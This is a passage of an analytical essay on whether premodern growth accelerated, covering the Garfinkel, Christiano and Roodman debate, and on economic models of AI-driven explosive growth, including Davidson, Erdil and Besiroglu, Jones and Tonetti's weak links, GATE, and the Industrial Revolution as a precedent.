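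More broadly, Garfinkel questions how much new ideas drove premodern growth. In China between 200 and 1800, much of the growth seems to have come from clearing and terracing land, spreading existing crops and using resources more efficiently. In an intentionally unfair example, he says Kremer's theory could imply that if Earth in 10,000 BCE had been large enough for today's population, its hunter-gatherers would soon have been innovating faster than we do. Roodman answers that economists' definition of technology includes institutions and culture, which might also improve faster when more societies experiment with them. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, adds that even a dramatic advance in manufacturing would hardly have affected total output in 1300, because most of the economy was farming. Some crafts could therefore have progressed considerably while total output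 grew slowly.

### Christiano on priors and the data after 1500

Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration. Without that evidence, he thinks the question depends on prior beliefs and better-documented periods, and that both favour continuous acceleration.

Before looking at the data, Christiano saw no reason to prefer two sudden jumps over a gradual but random increase. He had earlier objected to the many adjustable numbers in Hanson's model, and he repeats that objection against Garfinkel. He also suspects that people take the jumps seriously mainly because they grew up with stories about an agricultural and an industrial revolution. He argues that if rough guesses about ancient populations are too weak to support acceleration, then those stories are also too weak to support jumps.

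Growth sped up over several centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and a sum of three exponentials fits this acceleration badly. Christiano gives about equal weight to evidence from the period before farming, the farming era up to 1500, and the centuries since. On that view, discarding one uncertain comparison within the farming era changes little.

Garfinkel replied that growth after 1500 cannot be used to choose between the theories, because a phase transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration. Such a transition need not look like the sum of two exponentials, especially since new methods reached different countries at different times. Crops from the Americas could also have sped up growth without any long-run trend.

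Garfinkel favours a phase transition mostly because of the historical evidence. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people, saw little technological progress. Foragers, farmers and industrial workers also lived in very different economies. Christiano thought the British lead was the kind of accident that a random-growth model allows for. He thought China might well have industrialised within another few centuries, or perhaps a thousand years, which is a short delay on the timescale of such models.

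Neither side's prior is enough to settle the question. Christiano's point about adjustable numbers is fair, but Garfinkel's historical evidence does not come from fitting a curve. That evidence makes it harder to believe that growth followed a uniform process over twelve thousand years, though it is little help in determining whether growth rates were flat or rising before 1500.

### Roodman on B and on errors

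Roodman objected that the essay often tests whether B is 1, when what matters is whether B is above zero. His own estimate for world output is only 0.55. Evidence against Kremer's exact proportionality is therefore not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel agreed and admitted that his essay had switched between the two meanings. He had focused on B of 1 when discussing the radiocarbon graphs because they are too rough to show a smaller effect.

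The range of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes Kremer's value but includes zero, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate. Garfinkel suggested that, with accurate data, premodern growth would count as consistent with acceleration if B was not significantly below 0.5. His own regression is a borderline case by that standard.

Roodman's other objection, which he also makes to Hanson, was that Garfinkel had not stated what kind of errors each theory allows. A proper test assumes, for example, that errors are independent. If someone fits a curve that levels off in 1950 and population keeps rising, every later error has the same sign, which suggests that the curve is wrong.

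Roodman thought Garfinkel went too far in saying that the main regressions show only that growth had increased, because Kremer had checked his errors. That criticism is fair, but Kremer's errors tended to have the same sign in neighbouring periods, which counts against the model by Roodman's standard. Garfinkel answered that because the data are so poor, he would not put much weight on any premodern result that depends on how one models the errors.

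Roodman also conceded that nineteenth-century growth was unusually fast by the standards of his own model, and he said it was quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. He put significant weight on the possibility that all such episodes are in the past. But he knew of no simple theory that produces them, and he wanted one that explains how the state of an economy leads to the next episode.

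### Why a history of steps could still include another

In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky considered what would follow if Garfinkel were right. He thought the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. If better data ruled it out, the main alternative would be a series of growth modes, and that history gives no evidence that the present mode is the last.

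Karnofsky quotes an example from Hanson (2000) in which the next growth mode has a comparatively slow doubling time of two years. If it lasted twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, it would end after forty years, with output about a million times larger. Karnofsky concedes there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, so he regards this kind of extrapolation as a best guess. He also says his case for a future growth explosion would be somewhat weaker without a history of acceleration, although its theoretical part would be unaffected.

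In its report, Coefficient Giving similarly considers the ancient data too uncertain to choose between the two accounts, and expects that both the feedback loop and a structural change played a part. A history of step changes makes explosive growth this century less likely than a smooth acceleration would, but anyone who rules out explosive growth has to explain why there will be no further step. Garfinkel thought that, after two jumps, the chance of at least one more at some point should be above one half.

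The odds of another jump this century depend on how one measures the time between jumps. If jumps are equally likely in any year, two in 12,000 years suggest a chance of less than 2% per century. Christiano instead expects the wait for the next acceleration to be a small multiple of the economy's current doubling time. World output now doubles about every twenty years, or five times a century, while by Hanson's estimate the whole farming era lasted fewer than eight doublings. Measured in doublings, another jump this century would be unsurprising.

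Christiano said that, based on history, his answer to whether growth will soon accelerate is "maybe, maybe not", and that his view would not change much even if Garfinkel were right on every point. The disagreement about the past is harder to resolve. If B was 0.5 throughout the farming era, population should have grown about six times as fast between 1 and 1500 as it did just after 5000 BCE. In Kremer's figures it grew less than twice as fast, but the earlier rate comes from the speculative paragraph. Independent evidence on the earlier rate would be a better test than fitting another curve to the same numbers.

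## Models in which AI restores the old feedback loop

The demographic transition broke the loop in which more output led to more people and so to more ideas. If AI systems could do people's work in both research and production, extra output could pay for more of these systems, which would produce more ideas. Most growth models that include this possibility predict faster growth, but they differ on how much faster and how soon.

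### Machines in place of people

Kremer's condition for accelerating growth also applies to an economy run by machines. Suppose machines do all the work, so that capital, K, replaces people in the production function:

Y = A · K^(1−θ) · T^θ

People invest a constant share of output, s, in more machines, which never wear out. With the amount of land set to 1,

growth of K = s · Y/K = s · A · K^(−θ)

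A fixed fraction of the machines does research, which gets harder as technology advances:

growth of A = c · A^(−b) · K^λ

The number of machines grows ever faster if technology improves by enough to outweigh the crowding of machines on the same land:

growth of A > θ × growth of K

Technological progress also speeds up if the additional research machines outweigh the growing difficulty of research:

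λ × growth of K > b × growth of A

Both can be true at once only if λ is greater than bθ, the same condition as in the Malthusian model. If it holds, the economy moves towards a path on which both growth rates keep rising. If λ is less than bθ, growth slows.

For example, suppose the land share is 5%, λ is 1 and b is 3.1, the modern American estimate. (This example and the table below are illustrative arithmetic, not published estimates.) When the number of machines doubles, technology has to improve by 3.5% to keep output per machine constant. That makes research about 11% harder, but twice as many machines are doing it, so progress is 80% faster.

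This condition does not show how long the acceleration takes. Once the economy has settled on its long-run path, the growth rate of the number of machines rises by only 15% each time that number doubles. Technology has to outpace crowding by a wide margin to speed up investment, and doing so uses up more of the easier discoveries. The table shows how many years output growth takes to reach 30% a year from different starting points on this path.

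| Growth at the start | Years to reach 30% if b is 3.1 | Years to reach 30% if b is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 176 | 79 |
| 10% | 39 | 18 |
| 20% | 10 | 4 |

The feedback loop alone would take between several decades and nearly two centuries to raise growth from today's rate of about 3% to explosive rates. A forecast of 30% growth soon after full automation therefore depends on growth jumping first, for example because people can build machine workers cheaply and in large numbers.

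Automating research alone may not be enough to make growth accelerate. If people still did all other work, labour would limit output along with land. If the two had a combined weight of 0.6, λ would have to be above about 1.9 for growth to accelerate with b at 3.1, but only above 0.36 with Kremer's b of 0.6. In a review of growth models with AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it.

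### Davidson's 2021 report

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, considers whether world output could grow by 30% a year this century. At that rate, output would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. The post summarises his much longer report for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy.

In the long report, Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital and technology have been accumulable throughout history, but labour stopped being accumulable with the demographic transition, which he dates to around 1880. Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median first year of explosive growth, but Davidson doesn't trust models like it to describe the twentieth century, when labour wasn't accumulable. But AI that could replace workers would make labour accumulable again. Growth accelerated when labour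 was last accumulable, so he thinks we should expect the same by default.

Besides using the historical record, he looked for a theory that would explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily since 1900. He found that most such theories work only if some parameter has exactly the right value. He assigns a probability of about 75% to the explanation that a growing population supplied a growing number of researchers. Population growth is now slowing, so he expects income growth to slow as well without advanced AI. With AI that can replace workers, the same theory predicts explosive growth.

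The economists in the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find expected much less growth. Their average forecast for annual growth in income per person to 2100 was 2.1%, and every one of them was at least 90% confident that growth would be below 5%. Davidson gives these forecasts limited weight because the survey showed the economists growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI or the longer acceleration in growth.

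Coefficient Giving's report estimates a probability of more than 10% for explosive growth by 2100. This combines a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that it then leads to explosive growth. The first estimate relies on AI forecasts from 2021 or earlier, so it is probably more out of date than the second.

A common objection is that 30% is far above any growth rate the world has seen. Davidson replies that this reasoning would have been wrong repeatedly in the past, since growth had risen above its earlier range by 1400 and again by about 1900. Another objection is that AI would already be visible in economic data if explosive growth were near. He accepts this as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years of his report, but not to rule it out later in the century.

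### The cost of a digital worker

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same condition as above in different notation. In its model, people spend output on research instead of assigning machines to it, but this doesn't change the result. With the American estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates if the inputs that can be accumulated have a combined weight of at least 0.68, which is equivalent to a land share of at most 0.32.

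They also calculate how fast output could grow if technology did not improve at all. In this model, labour has a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, and people can invest in both because AI systems count as labour. Annual growth is above 30% if a system that replaces one worker costs less than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people invest. At 20%, the limit is about $15,000.

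They estimate the actual cost by guessing that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, matching that would cost about $15,000, right at the limit. But if the brain performs ten times as many calculations, a digital worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so at that pace a tenfold difference would disappear in a little over eight years.

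This calculation shows how growth could jump before the ideas loop takes effect, but it leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which many jobs would need, and the rise in chip prices that huge new demand would cause. It also assumes that an AI system needs about as much computation as a brain, an estimate that might be far too high or far too low.

Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to history. They credit the theory that links ideas to population with explaining three facts: growth accelerated under Malthusian conditions, world growth stopped rising after population growth slowed, and long-run output growth has never been far above the fastest population growth. But they find their argument persuasive even if the theory explains the past poorly.

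They think AI is about as likely as not to lead to both widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century. Davidson's figure of 10% is much lower, but it was a minimum, so the two estimates are consistent.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The models so far assume that machines can do everything. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones objected that a few tasks might be hard to automate and limit total output, however productive machines become at everything else. In their model, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both production and research. But automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth temporarily, so faster growth lasts only while more tasks are being automated.

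Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, even an unlimited amount of one task can't make up for a lack of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs someone to lift patients.

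Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and with that value of σ, total output would rise by less than 1% if machines did all software work with infinite productivity. If AI did the same for half of all paid labour, roughly the share that is cognitive work, output would rise by less than 20%.

These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that workers stay idle after AI takes over their tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use an almost identical formula but let all labour and capital move to the remaining tasks. The next table applies both formulas to an economy in which every task initially has the same weight and AI performs the automated tasks without limit.

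| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.3, no one moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, no one moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 25% | 1.8 times | 7 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 7 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Both assumptions about workers are extreme. A programmer can't become a nurse overnight, but few people would stay idle for decades while wages for nursing rose. If only 10% of tasks were left, the gain would be large under most of these assumptions, and whether growth was explosive would depend on how long the change took. A 27-fold increase averages 39% a year over ten years, but 12% over thirty.

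Erdil and Besiroglu prefer a higher σ than Jones and Tonetti because estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the American economy range from 0.45 to 0.87. But as Jones and Tonetti point out, this elasticity differs from the one between tasks when firms can also change which tasks they automate, so the published estimates don't settle which σ is right.

The full model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* lets workers move and includes the ideas loop, in which automation leads to more ideas and these lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run it with two rates of machine improvement. If machines continue to improve relative to workers as fast as they have in American business since 1950, or 3.6 percentage points a year, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast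 as in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

In Jones and Tonetti's main version of the slow case, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but so slowly that it makes little difference this century. Until about 2100, this version is indistinguishable from one in which machines take over every task and from one in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth rates over the next few decades would therefore be poor evidence of whether an explosion was coming, so the slow case supports sceptics of explosive growth less than it appears to.

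All of these forecasts depend on how fast automation happened in the past, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each year. They call this measurement "heroic" and describe their numbers as preliminary. If automation was actually half as fast, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, already reports 13% growth by 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

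Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices at enormous speed but a person still has to decide which ones to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of such tasks.

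Weak links can also make the eventual acceleration more abrupt, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose σ is 0.5, displaced workers can all move to the remaining tasks, and AI takes over 1% of the original tasks each year. Output grows by 2% in the first year and by 23% in the year when the share left to people falls from 10% to 9%. It quadruples when that share falls from 2% to 1%. If automation proceeds steadily until it is complete, growth should therefore be explosive near the end, even after decades of modest growth. The weak-link objection is much stronger if some important tasks stay with people permanently, perhaps because customers want a human carer or the law requires a human judge.

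### Investment, land, energy and regulation

Cheap digital workers would still need chips, power plants and factories, which take time to build. China, the fastest-growing large economy, grew by about 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018 while catching up with richer countries. Explosive growth would have to be roughly three times as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years would reduce the growth rate only slightly, as long as the capital stock can expand by around 30% a year. They think it can, because AI would also help build it. This reply is weaker than their others because the objection is largely about whether factories and power plants can multiply that fast.

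*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research institute Epoch AI, includes the cost of building quickly. If capital grows by a fraction *g* in a year, each unit of new capital costs *a*·*g*/2 more than its normal price, where *a* measures how hard it is to expand. If *a* is two years, new capital costs 3% more when the capital stock grows by 3% in a year, and 30% more when it grows by 30%. Users can change *a*, σ and the weight of land.

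GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, because including it would often make growth hyperbolic and the model hard to solve. Growth speeds up instead because AI turns labour into something people can accumulate. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* says the model can still produce explosive growth, with more than a fifth of world output going into AI each year, even if investors are unsure how much work AI will be able to automate.

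GATE's investment figures show how far the model is from describing the real economy. According to Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, the model puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project over several years. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that. Epoch AI considered whether the world was underinvesting and came to expect explosive growth in a wider range of scenarios. But GATE assumes a single planner who maximises everyone's welfare and, in the basic version, knows in advance how automation will go. Real investors know much less and capture only part of the benefit, so the gap may also mean that the model overstates how fast automation would happen.

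Land and energy must eventually limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the solar energy reaching the Earth is about a thousand times the energy people use, and that people have built on only 1.5% of habitable land. They say output could grow a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency, which would allow explosive growth if it took twenty years or less. But that increase over twenty years averages 26% a year, slightly below their threshold for explosive growth, so it would have to happen within about seventeen and a half years.

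In the simple model with a land share of 5%, land matters even less. If technology stopped improving, the number of machines would have to double twenty times, or grow a millionfold, before crowding halved their growth rate. But this assumes the share stays at 5%. If some mineral or source of energy turned out to be hard to replace, its share would rise as it became scarce, much as the shares of the weak links do. The share can also fall. The estimates for England suggest that land's share fell when coal came into use.

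Regulation could block growth by limiting how AI companies train their systems or where anyone may use them. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this unlikely because countries would compete for the economic and military advantages, and because training would get cheaper and harder to monitor. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, noting that treaties have slowed the spread of these weapons but not stopped it. They also point out that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and prohibited exports of machinery, yet both left the country between the 1780s and the 1840s.

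The English example concerns technology that other countries wanted. A ban on AI in a country's own courts or hospitals is different, because the authorities can see the activity. A permanent ban would also create the kind of weak link that limits output. Davidson responds to such objections that one country without these limits would be enough. But for world output to grow by 30%, that country would have to be large already or grow very fast until it became large.

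Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of these objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but the chance that at least one of them does can still be substantial. They warn against multiplying the probabilities, because many of the objections depend on the same σ and would tend to be right or wrong together.

### Automating AI research first

Recent models often start with AI research, because AI systems may be able to improve themselves before they can do most other jobs. In this smaller feedback loop, better software lets existing chips do more work, including more software research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen within one year. Faster AI progress would speed up economic growth only if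 the better systems then took over more work outside AI research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector also helps research in others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

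This result requires strikingly little automation outside software, but it is very sensitive to how strongly the sectors help each other, which nobody has measured well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with economic feedback included, as future work.

Another difficulty is that these models usually measure AI progress with a single number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that make AI cheaper from those that let it do new tasks. The distinction is important if weak links matter, because halving the cost of a task that AI already does cheaply adds very little to output, while a system that can do one of the remaining tasks removes a limit on everything else. Software could therefore improve rapidly while the economy grew slowly, if most of the improvement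 only made existing abilities cheaper. GATE has the same limitation, and its documentation notes that important thresholds could come earlier or later than the model projects.

### How much depends on growth before 1500

Most of these results don't use the ancient data, so errors in the population figures before 1500 wouldn't change them. The condition λ > bθ follows from the equations, and the modern estimate of b comes from American research since the 1930s. The calculation of a digital worker's cost uses present-day prices, and Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data from 1950 onwards.

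Davidson's default expectation depends on the older record. He treats the Malthusian past as the only period in which people could observe the loop in a real economy, so his expectation has much less support if Garfinkel is right that growth did not accelerate between the spread of farming and about 1500. Erdil and Besiroglu also use that record to estimate roughly how often something stops an acceleration. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the start of farming, and they count one new obstacle over that period, the slowdown in population growth. From this they get a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold, an estimate that is only as reliable as the ancient growth rate used to calculate it. After looking at specific resources, they settle on a much lower figure.

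The answer to the objection that 30% growth is unprecedented needs only the rise in growth since 1400.

Flat growth before 1500 would also be weaker evidence against a future acceleration than it seems. With the modern b, the old loop would not have produced acceleration at early England's large land share, but an economy of machines with a land share of 5% could still accelerate. If growth did accelerate when land was that important, the loop must have been strong, and it should work more easily in an economy that depends less on land. Both inferences assume that machines would improve technology in much the same way as people did, which past growth rates cannot confirm.

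## The Industrial Revolution as a precedent for tenfold acceleration

People who take explosive growth seriously often cite the Industrial Revolution, when growth became more than ten times as fast and never fell back to its old rate. Someone in 1700 who dismissed the possibility of such a rise would have been wrong, so disbelief at another tenfold rise proves little. Mint's *What if AI made the world’s economic growth explode?* gives the usual version of the argument, in which world output grew by 0.1% a year for seventeen centuries and by 2.8% a year in the twentieth century.

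The argument leaves out how rarely such disbelief has been wrong. Anyone in 1300, 1400, 1500 or 1900 who dismissed the prospect of a lasting tenfold rise would have been right for the rest of their life.

### Clancy's comparison with ordinary years

British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652. From 1850 to 1913 it grew by about 1.02% a year, roughly fifteen times as fast. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, starts from these figures but considers the analogy with AI misleading. He argues that single years with growth at ten times the long-run average were relatively common when the Industrial Revolution began but are much rarer today.

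Much of this contrast is arithmetic. Ten times 0.07% is only 0.7%, and a good harvest could easily raise output by more than that. If annual growth followed a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical year is from the average) of 5 percentage points, about 45% of years would have exceeded 0.7%. With a standard deviation of 1 point, about a quarter still would have. Income per person in the leading economies now grows by about 2% a year, and ten times that is 20%. If the standard deviation today is 2.5 points, a 20% year is more than seven standard deviations above the average and should practically never happen.

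Clancy also measures the acceleration in standard deviations of annual growth. By that measure, an equally large acceleration today would raise growth in the leading economies to around 2.8% a year, which would be a clear improvement but far below 20%.

A simple calculation of this kind, with the assumed standard deviations above instead of Clancy's, has four steps:

1. British growth rose from 0.07% to 1.02%, a gain of 0.95 percentage points.
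2. Dividing by the early standard deviation of 5 points gives 0.19 standard deviations.
3. Multiplying by today's standard deviation of 2.5 points gives 0.48 points.
4. Adding this to current growth of 2% gives about 2.5% a year.

The result depends on how large annual swings are today compared with those before industrialisation. If they were equally large, the last step would add 0.95 points and give about 3%. Clancy's 2.8% is close to that, so using his measure is much like assuming that the Industrial Revolution added about one percentage point to growth, rather than multiplying it by fifteen, as in the common argument.

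### Good years and lasting averages

The early standard deviation is a questionable yardstick. Most people farmed, so a wet summer could cut output sharply and a dry one could restore it a year later. Some of the recorded swings are probably errors, since historians had to reconstruct annual output from incomplete records. An error in one year's level distorts growth in both that year and the next. If random errors in the level are typically 3%, they alone give annual growth a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Removing them from the example would reduce the early standard deviation from 5 points to about 2.6 and raise the equivalent growth rate today from 2.5% to 2.9%.

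A larger problem is that one year of high growth is very different from a high average over decades. Growth of 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913 raised income per person by about 90%, while 0.07% would have raised it by less than 5%. People in 1700 had seen many years of 1% growth, usually followed by bad ones, but they had not seen income nearly double within a lifetime and keep rising.

Averaging over longer periods shows how much this matters. All the numbers in the table below are assumed. In early Britain, nearly all of the 5-point standard deviation comes from swings that soon reverse, and only 1 point from changes that last. For today's standard deviation of 2.5 points, one column assumes that every swing has a lasting effect on the level of income, and the other assumes that most swings reverse, leaving 0.8 points that last.

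| Growth averaged over | British acceleration, in early standard deviations | Equivalent growth today if swings last | Equivalent growth today if most swings reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 years | 1.6 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 50 years | 5.5 | 4.0% | 2.7% |

The acceleration during the Industrial Revolution is far outside anything that came before when compared with fifty-year averages. It therefore remains remarkable even though good years were frequent and it looks trivial next to growth in single years. But longer averages don't support the tenfold figure either, because they also change what counts as remarkable today. In the table, the equivalent growth rate never exceeds 4%. The last column may be more realistic for the United States, where income growth has been fairly steady for two centuries.

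Long-run averages also suggest that a sustained tenfold acceleration in growth was rare before industrialization. English workers' yearly incomes rose by about 0.3% a year between 1270 and 1440, more than four times Clancy's long-run average, but mainly because the plague had made workers scarce. According to From Poverty to Progress' *How the Railroad Transformed Britain and Enabled Global Economic Growth*, which uses Maddison's data, British output per person grew by roughly 0.5% a year from 1650 to 1830. That is about seven times Clancy's average, and the period includes the start of the industrial acceleration.

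Elsewhere, periods of growth ended. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* reports that Swedish and Portuguese incomes were lower in 1800 than in 1550, and that more than a century of relative stagnation followed the Dutch golden age. A Dutch observer in 1650 would have been wrong to expect growth to continue, even though it had lasted for generations.

In modern times, only countries that were catching up have grown very fast for long periods. Tooze, in *Chartbook 450*, quotes Branko Milanović's figures of 8.1% a year per person for China from 1978 to 2022 and 7.1% for Japan from 1952 to 1991. China's income per person rose about 31-fold in those 44 years, which shows that an economy can build and reorganise at that speed for decades. But China's rate was still only about four times the usual rate in the leading economies.

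There is also no obvious reason why the size of medieval harvest swings should limit what a new technology can do. If English weather had been twice as erratic and the Industrial Revolution had gone as it did, the calculation above would give 2.2% for today instead of 2.5%. Clancy's comparison is a good answer to the claim that 20% growth now is no stranger than 1% growth was in 1700, but it has little support as a forecast. Even Moll and Imas (2026), who consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, regard 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

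### How the multiple depends on the measure and the baseline

The factor of fifteen applies to British output per person between two particular periods. Other measures, places or periods give very different factors. In the next table, the world figures come from Mint, and the technology figures are Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred estimates for England.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Multiple | Gain in percentage points |
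|---|---|---|---|---|
| British output per person | 0.07% (1252–1652) | 1.02% (1850–1913) | 15 | 0.95 |
| British output per person, later baseline | 0.5% (1650–1830) | 1.02% (1850–1913) | 2 | 0.5 |
| World output | 0.1% (before 1700) | 2.8% (20th century) | 28 | 2.7 |
| World output, later baseline | 0.5% (1700–1820) | 2.8% (20th century) | 6 | 2.3 |
| English technology | 0% (1250–1600) | 0.5% (1810–1860) | undefined | 0.5 |
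| English technology, later baseline | 0.2% (1600–1800) | 0.5% (1810–1860) | 2.5 | 0.3 |

World output grew faster than output per person partly because population grew too. The distinction matters less for forecasts about AI, because human population growth is now slow and almost all of any acceleration would be in output per person. The British per-person figures are therefore the more suitable precedent for a rise in living standards. There is more reason to use total output if AI systems are treated as additional workers, since much of nineteenth-century growth also came from additional workers.

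The size of the acceleration is least certain for technology. In the abstract of *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark writes that growth in measured efficiency rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, apparently within fifty years of 1800. That is about a tenfold increase if "close to zero" means 0.1%, and about a hundredfold if it means 0.01%. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate 0% growth for the centuries before 1600, which would make the multiple undefined.

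Small errors in medieval data have a similar effect on the factor of fifteen. Growth of 0.07% a year for 400 years adds up to 32%. If the true level of output per person in 1252 was 15% higher than the estimate, early growth was only 0.035% a year and the later rate was 29 times as fast. If the true level was 15% lower, early growth was 0.11% a year and the later rate was nine times as fast. The increase in the growth rate stays between 0.91 and 0.99 percentage points.

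Rough estimates of growth before the Industrial Revolution can differ enough to change the size of the acceleration several-fold. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* gives growth of 0.01% a year before the Industrial Revolution, 0.1% from around 1750, 1% from around 1870 and 2% today, a 200-fold increase. It also says that people five generations ago were about twice as rich as people in the time of Jesus. A doubling over roughly 1,850 years is growth of about 0.04% a year, which makes the increase to today's rate only 50-fold. Both starting rates are reasonable as rough descriptions of very slow growth, but they are too imprecise for calculating how many times growth has increased.

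Percentage points are therefore the more reliable measure of what happened, but they may not be the right guide to what could happen next. In Kremer's model, twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so the growth rate doubles. If AI worked in a similar way, it would make more sense to express its effect as a multiple. Choosing between the two measures requires a theory of what causes growth, which we can't get from the Industrial Revolution alone.

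### What one acceleration can establish

Even without an exact multiple, the Industrial Revolution shows that a leading economy's growth rate can change by a large factor and stay changed. In the estimates above, British output per person grew much faster after 1850 than in any earlier period of similar length, and its growth did not return to the medieval rate.

On the podcast Hear This Idea (2024), Tamay Besiroglu said that people commonly define explosive growth as ten times the rate in the leading economies, and that this is roughly the acceleration since the farming era. The tenfold threshold is thus partly based on the Industrial Revolution, so the match between the two is not evidence that AI would accelerate growth by that much.

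Each step in Mint's series was also a smaller multiple than the one before. World growth rose fivefold after 1700, then almost fourfold by the end of the nineteenth century, and then by half in the twentieth. These gains were 0.4, 1.4 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither sequence points to a tenfold rise next. World growth would reach about 4% if it rose by another 1.4 points, the largest previous gain, and 14% if it rose fivefold again, the largest previous multiple.

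AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) raises the possibility that the Industrial Revolution was not a separate jump in growth. In its self-described "very crude analysis", which plots the economy's doubling time against its size, the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. If so, a forecaster should extrapolate the whole curve instead of assuming another similar jump. But Roodman, who fitted such a curve, found nineteenth-century growth surprisingly fast even relative to the curve, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it implies.

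British growth took about two centuries to rise from 0.07% to 1%. A recent statement by more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'*, warns of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The Industrial Revolution offers little support for the claim about speed. Railways spread during what was then the largest investment boom in history, yet Nicholas Crafts estimated that at their peak they added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, as *From Poverty to Progress* reports. Raising growth from 2% to 20% would take an increase about seventy times as large. AI could have a larger effect than railways because it could do far more kinds of work, but that argument rests on the technology rather than on historical precedent.

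A transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution does not have to mean very high growth either. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, points out that Britain's total output grew by 2.3% a year in its strongest period, close to the American average of 2.2% from 2000 to 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) makes a similar point about the half-century after 1870, when electricity, consumer goods and fast travel changed daily life, apparently without extreme growth rates. AI could change how most people live and work while growth stays in single digits.

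The Industrial Revolution is a more useful precedent if we ask what caused it and whether the same cause is at work now. *Explosive growth from substitution* applies this approach to the replacement of land by coal, and treats today's growth rate as very weak evidence about the rate after AI has grown by another factor of ten. On this view, the size of the next acceleration would depend on how much labour AI can replace and at what cost, neither of which can be inferred from British growth rates.

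## Growth forecasts of 2026 that start from tasks

Most economists who forecast the effect of AI on growth start by dividing today's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. They then estimate how many of these tasks AI will perform and how much cheaper it will make each one. This method doesn't require growth rates from before the twentieth century.

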